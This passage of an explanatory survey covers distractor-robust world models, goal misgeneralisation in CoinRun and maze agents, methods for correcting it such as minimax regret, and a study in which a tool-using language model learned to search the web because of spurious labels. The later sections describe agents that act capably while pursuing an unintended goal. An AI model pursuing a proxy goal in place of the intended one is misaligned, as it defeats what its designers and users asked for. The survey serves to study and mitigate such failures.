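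The version with reconstruction has the same architecture as VIBES, and changing only the objective lowered the mean from 701 to 417. That version still did much better than DreamerV3, which Freed and colleagues think may be due to differences in architecture. Reconstruction made almost no difference on the running cheetah, and on the walking task its average was higher than that of VIBES, though that difference could be due to chance.

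VIBES scored 102 points higher than HRSSM on average, but 55 of those points come from one task, Reacher-easy, the only one where the difference is statistically significant. On the other five tasks, VIBES averaged 655 and HRSSM 599.

Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter least when the task is deterministic and the images show everything relevant. In that case, the encoder can't change the uncertainty of the best prediction from the history, so the adversary's term is constant. The simulator is deterministic, but a moving camera and a busy background can hide part of the robot. Removing the adversary lowered the average on every task, though only slightly on Reacher-easy.

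### A target that no action can move

Only VIBES and its version without the adversary solved Reacher-easy, although it looks simpler than the other tasks. The target appears in a new place in each episode, and the arm cannot move it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what actions influence and so represent the target poorly. VIBES has to predict the reward from its latent state, which requires the target's position.

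StarWM's results support this explanation, since adding reward prediction to its attention roughly doubled the return on Reacher in front of a continuous video. But reward prediction can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and HRSSM also predict reward. The version of VIBES with reconstruction keeps the reward term too, yet it averaged 360, with a confidence interval of ±280. Reconstructing the background probably leaves less room in that version's code for the small target. HRSSM has no decoder, but its random masks may sometimes hide the target.

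To see what the encoder had kept, Freed and colleagues took a sample of Reacher-easy images and searched for the images with the most similar codes. The matches had different backgrounds and body colours but the same position of the arm relative to the target. In some matches, the arm and target were rotated together around the centre, which does not change the movements that solve the task. The encoder grouped these scenes together without being explicitly trained to, so its codes contained less information than the simulator's list of joint angles.

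### Lifting a cube in front of real rooms

Results on robot manipulation give less support to the idea that a good policy needs an invariant representation. Zhu and colleagues introduced Realistic ManiSkill, in which a simulated arm works in front of pictures of real indoor scenes. Freed and colleagues used 88 scenes, each fixed for a whole episode, and tested lifting a cube and turning a tap handle. They compared VIBES with two sizes of DreamerV3, using six training runs per method. They also measured how often an image's five nearest neighbours from other episodes in the latent space had the same background.

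| | VIBES | DreamerV3-12M | DreamerV3-1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned parameters | 3.3 million | 10.5 million | 0.7 million |
| Return, Lift Cube | 562 ± 69 | 607 ± 10 | 435 ± 87 |
| Return, Turn Faucet | 757 ± 76 | 851 ± 70 | 105 ± 27 |
| Same background, Lift Cube | 8.0% | 40.9% | – |
| Same background, Turn Faucet | 5.6% | 41.0% | – |

The larger DreamerV3 had a higher average return on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. Its latent space was organised largely by room, though keeping the background did not visibly harm its policy. An encoder that ignored the background would find the same room about 1.1% of the time, so VIBES had discarded most, but not all, of the background.

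This does not contradict the results on the Distracting Control Suite. A fixed room is much easier to store than a moving video, because the model needs to encode it only once per episode. The 88 rooms also gave the policy plenty of evidence that the background doesn't affect the right action. Training and testing used the same rooms, so a policy that reacted badly to an unfamiliar room would not have lost any reward. The experiment shows that a representation can retain a familiar nuisance factor and still support good control, much as encoders that captured the lighting did in the study by Dong and colleagues.

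DreamerV3-12M has about three times as many parameters as VIBES. The smallest DreamerV3 did much worse, so storing the rooms may well require a larger model, but without a DreamerV3 of about 3 million parameters to compare, we can't tell how much of the extra size is necessary. VIBES's total includes 1.9 million parameters for the adversary, which the agent doesn't need after training. DreamerV3 also collected about 203,000 steps of experience, twice as many as VIBES.

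Freed and colleagues' table also includes older methods, with scores copied from Sun and colleagues: 284 and 278 for HRSSM, 274 and 47 for TIA, 155 and 71 for Denoised MDP, and 83 and 92 for RePo. In the table, every method designed to ignore distractors, apart from VIBES, scores far below plain DreamerV3. But the copied scores are weak evidence of how the older methods would do in the newer set-up, because Sun and colleagues used an unofficial version of DreamerV3 that scored only 138 on Turn Faucet, while the official one scored 851 in the later experiment. This sixfold difference also casts some doubt on HRSSM's original advantage over DreamerV3 on that task.

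The adversary made learning more reliable on Turn Faucet, the harder task. Without it, two of six training runs failed to learn the task, and the average fell to 365. Removing the adversary made no significant difference on Lift Cube.

### One reward or many

VIBES uses a single reward function to learn which information to discard. Freed and colleagues list this as a limitation, because information that is useless for one task may be essential for the next, and the agent then has to relearn its representation. In the rotated scenes of Reacher-easy, for example, the encoder learned to ignore the absolute angle. If the next task were to point the arm towards the top of the image, the agent would need that angle, even though the robot and its joints were the same.

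Large general-purpose world models take the opposite approach. Dreamer 4 (2025) learns from unlabelled video before it has a particular task, so it has no reward signal for determining what to leave out. Its representation can serve many tasks but requires a much larger model and far more data. Freed and colleagues did not include Dreamer 4 in their experiments because it learns several tasks from recorded human demonstrations, whereas VIBES learns one task by interacting with its environment.

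Whether a world model should discard the background depends on how often the task changes and how much the background varies. A robot that lifts the same cube all day in front of a busy road has little use for the road, and a small model that discards it will have more capacity left for the cube. A household robot may have to lift a cube in the morning and find the kitchen in the afternoon. DreamerV3's latent space, which groups images by room, would be a better starting point for finding the kitchen.

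## CoinRun and tool-using language models: when a wrong cue predicts reward

A world model can discard a video playing behind a robot without loss because the video never predicts reward, but in the platform game CoinRun, a feature the designer doesn't care about can predict reward perfectly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to show that an agent can keep its skills in a changed environment and still head for the wrong place.

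### The coin at the end of the level

A program generates each level of CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, in all 100,000 training levels. They trained the agent on images for 200 million steps with PPO, the algorithm used in the CartPole demonstration. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

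The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with ten random seeds.

The agent often touches the coin anyway, because the coin lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding hazards rather than seeking the coin, since in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

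When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it to the end roughly a third as often. Randomising more levels, up to 20%, helped further. This is surprising, because an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in over half of the randomised levels. When 2% of levels are randomised, ignoring the coin lowers the agent's success rate in training by only about 0.9 percentage points. Episode length may help explain the result. An agent that misses the coin can stay in the level until the time limit of 1,000 steps, so the randomised levels can make up much more than 2% of its experience.

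Exceptions confined to part of the level can also be enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied the size of the region where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

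### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward R earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, R′. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

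To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R), p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

The probability p_agt is how likely the path is if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals R. The probability p_dev is how likely the path is if the agent has no goal and follows a simple rule d that links what it senses to an action, averaged over such rules. The weights η in these averages are the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. A policy misgeneralises if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

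Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths that they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the table mean a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders after starting in an unfamiliar place | 72 | 69 |

The definition correctly treats the second path as goal-directed and the third as a capability failure. But in a large environment, the plausible goals are hard to list and the sums become too long to compute, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on the agent's behaviour.

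### Two designers with the same training data

One designer might want the agent to collect the coin, while another might want it to reach the end of the level. In the original training levels, the agent does both at the same moment, so the two designers would give it the same rewards for the same observations and actions. Any loss computed from these observations, actions and rewards would therefore be the same for both designers.

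Suppose an algorithm learns from the record to go for the coin. Because the two designers supplied identical records, they get the same agent, which satisfies only the first designer. No algorithm that learns from this record alone can satisfy both. A loss may still favour one of the policies, for example because it is simpler, but it favours the same policy whichever designer is using it.

This limits every kind of representation discussed so far. An encoder can satisfy a bisimulation metric by encoding either the coin or the wall, and an inverse model need not encode the coin at all. Comparing training environments doesn't help unless the coin moves in one of them, and CMID has no examples of the coin away from the wall to learn from.

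Disentanglement doesn't remove the problem either. Even if an encoder separated the coin from the wall, the policy could still follow the wrong coordinate, as the CartPole agents did.

The CoinRun agent shows that an encoder may do little to determine which goal is learned from its output. PPO trains a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward, and in this agent both read the output of the same convolutional network. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they then let the agent walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times that it reached the wall, although in a typical episode the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned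 to assign high value to the wall, so the same representation supported two different wrong goals.

### What makes one feature win

The agent's choice is still not random, because the network and its training history can bias it. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape.

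Brown and Young, whose maze agents mostly relied on shape, tried to predict such choices from an agent's training. They combined three colours and four shapes into 12 possible goals. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession, with 3 million steps of PPO for each. Some mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on reward.

Their predictor, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object is a vector φ with a 1 for each of its features, such as "red" and "cross". Its value to the agent is

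v(φ) = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, shared by all the agents, that describes how easily the network learns each feature. When objects A and B are in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

e^v(A) / ( e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1 )

The 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal g changes w in the direction Sᵀφ_g until the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If w starts at zero, another object φ′ then has the value

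v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

The diagonal entries of SSᵀ measure salience, or how strongly each feature drives generalisation. The fit to all the agents gave values of 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Shapes aren't always more salient than colours, since blue and red both score higher than the diamond. Black probably scores low because the maze walls are also black.

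We can use the fitted numbers to predict what an agent trained on a red cross will do. The red cross is the target, so its value is 1/τ = 1.43, while a blue cross has a value of 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should reach the blue cross first about 50% of the time, the red ring first 29% of the time, and neither 21% of the time.

The same model explains why earlier training can block later learning. An agent trained first on a red diamond already gives a red cross a value of 0.60. Training it next on the red cross only has to raise that value by 0.83, rather than by 1.43 from zero, so the agent learns less about the cross shape. Brown and Young observed this in the real agents. Training on the second goal strengthened their preference for red, and they valued the cross much less than agents trained only on the red cross.

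The table compares predictions with behaviour across all the agents. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, averaged over the tests.

| Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Latent model, last training goal only | 0.204 |
| Latent model, both goals but not their order | 0.153 |
| Latent model, both goals in order | 0.151 |
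| A separate value fitted to every object for every agent | 0.092 |

The last row uses the test choices, so no model of this form could do better. Taking the first training goal into account clearly helps, but the order of the goals matters little on average. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

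These results come from one kind of maze, one network design and one training run per agent. The earlier maze experiment, which used different objects and a different network, found a preference for colour, so the salience values don't necessarily carry over to other setups. But a designer can still use the general finding by measuring which features a network tends to follow when reward doesn't determine the choice, and by avoiding making a salient one coincide with the goal.

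### Correcting the goal after training

A small amount of other information might help an agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level when reward alone isn't enough to. Armstrong and colleagues had their agent explore 50 of the changed levels for 50 steps each, collecting images but no rewards. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps using that function as its reward.

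| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% |

Choosing between the two candidates adds the one bit of information that the original data lacked. The version without that bit still improved, because an agent can collect the coin and then continue to the end. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, though enemies and obstacles may have caused some of those failures. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates, so other researchers can't easily check which part of it produced the gain.

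A disentangled representation could make this kind of correction easier. If the coin and the wall have separate coordinates, a designer only has to determine which coordinate the policy should use, but if the representation mixes them, the designer may have to retrain the encoder.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) tried this approach in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their agents copied an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from reward. In their main example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions well but is useless for driving. Removing the dashboard from the images can therefore improve the network's driving, even though the network receives less information.

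For tasks with images, they first trained a β-VAE, the kind of encoder used in DARLA, to give the factors separate coordinates. They then trained one policy to work with many different subsets of those coordinates:

π( a | z ⊙ G, G )

Here z is the code, and G is a list of zeros and ones that switches each coordinate off or on. G is random during training. The right G was then found either by running the policy with different subsets of coordinates and comparing the returns, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. Policies selected this way did better than ordinary imitation.

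The interventions showed which factors mattered, and the disentangled code made the search manageable, because ten coordinates have 1,024 subsets and the encoder does not need to be retrained for each one. The method still needs an encoder that has separated the cause from the misleading cue. In CoinRun, that would probably require images from levels where the coin is away from the wall, and a designer who had those levels could also train the agent on them directly.

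### Minimax regret: searching for the levels that matter

A designer may not know which levels would expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them automatically. The method changes how often the agent trains on each level, without modifying the encoder.

They first divide levels by whether an agent can lose reward by pursuing the wrong goal. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so they call the level non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is distinguishing, because an agent that heads for the corner can lose reward.

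Ordinary training maximises the average return over all training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training leaves, some policy within that error of the best average pursues the wrong goal in deployment. They don't prove that training will find such a policy.

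Their alternative is to minimise the largest regret. The regret of a policy π in level θ is the return that it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese far from the corner.

The basic theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in every level and have zero regret. If a policy's worst regret is within ε of this minimum, it loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average in any mixture of levels. This guarantee holds even if the agent doesn't know what the wrong goal is, but the adversary must be able to produce levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, and the reward must be correct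 in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

They tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed.

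With ordinary training, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a general rule. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%. The most advanced, ACCEL, edits difficult levels to make similar ones. When ACCEL could calculate each level's best possible return exactly, it was robust in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

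In practice an agent has to estimate that best return, usually by taking the highest return it has ever achieved in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Levels with few chests rarely produce a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best return there.

The results without any levels that distinguish the two goals match the argument about the two designers. The adversary could not find such levels if the edits could not create them. Versions of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese away from the corner sometimes prevented the failure, because the simulator then supplied rewards that distinguished the two goals.

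### Preparing for a change in a hidden cause

Some correlations have a hidden cause that may change later. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that has met heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because of people's daily routines. A festival could bring heavy traffic at night, and a policy that judges traffic by brightness might then fail.

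Standard robust reinforcement learning prepares for the worst case within some distance of the training environment. But a small distance may not include heavy traffic at night, and a large one also includes many situations that would never occur, which makes the policy too cautious. Ding and colleagues instead vary the hidden cause c. Each part i of the next state depends on it:

sᵢ′ ~ Pᵢ( · | s, a, c )

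The policy maximises its return under the worst distribution of c within distance σ of the training distribution. The rules Pᵢ stay the same, so changing c produces new combinations that could occur in the world.

Ding and colleagues prove that if σ is above ½, there are problems in which their best robust policy beats the standard robust policy by at least T/8, where T is the number of steps in an episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least an eighth of the maximum possible return. This bound holds however large a distance the standard method uses. The theorem doesn't show how common such problems are. In experiments, their algorithm did better than all the methods they compared it with on eight driving and robot manipulation tasks.

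The formulation takes the reward for each state as given, which is reasonable when a designer can score a car's progress and collisions in any traffic. To apply it to CoinRun, we would have to assume that a coin in the middle of a level earns a reward and the wall alone does not, but that was the original question.

### Language models that search because of a label

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can pick up misleading cues too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a model that could search the web or run Python code while answering questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

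In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one type. For example, they might add a made-up web-index label to every factual question. The rules "search if the question is factual" and "search if the label is present" then fit the training questions equally well. To distinguish between these rules, the researchers tested each model on mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often each model searched the web, which these problems don't require.

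| Cue | DeepMath: with / without cue | GSM8K: with / without cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The training problems came from DeepMath, which contains hard problems, while GSM8K contains simpler ones that the model had not trained on. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the effect comes from training.

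Checking only the answers could miss this behaviour. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. With the instruction about tags, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Searching can't account for that whole drop, because the search rate was only 9.5%.

Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had little effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems. The model improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that it may never have learned a reliable habit of using Python that a cue could trigger. They add that the cue's meaning also seems to matter, because code cues attached to factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, far less than search-related cues did. As in Brown and Young's mazes, a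 model's earlier training appears to make some cues easier to learn than others. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The researchers then weakened the correlation for the instruction about tags. At 100%, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 80%, the increase was still 11.7 points, and at 70% it disappeared. In CoinRun, an exception rate of 2% had been enough for a large improvement. The difference may arise because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, while a language model can search needlessly, ignore the results and still earn full reward for a correct answer.

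Yang and colleagues' remedy penalizes needless searches. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, classifies each tool call as necessary or unnecessary for answering the question, and each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5. This changes the reward but leaves the encoder and the training questions as they were. It cut the cue's effect on searching to 0.3 points or less in every test, without lowering overall accuracy on mathematics.

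It is less clear how the penalty worked. With a perfect correlation, no mathematics problem in training carries the cue, so the judge never penalises a search on a mathematics problem with the cue. The penalty may have taught the model that mathematics problems don't need searches, which would be the intended lesson. Or it may have made the model reluctant to search at all, since the judge can reject a search for any fact that a competent model should already know. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects only on mathematics, where both explanations predict almost no searching. Testing the same models on factual questions that require a search would distinguish the two explanations.
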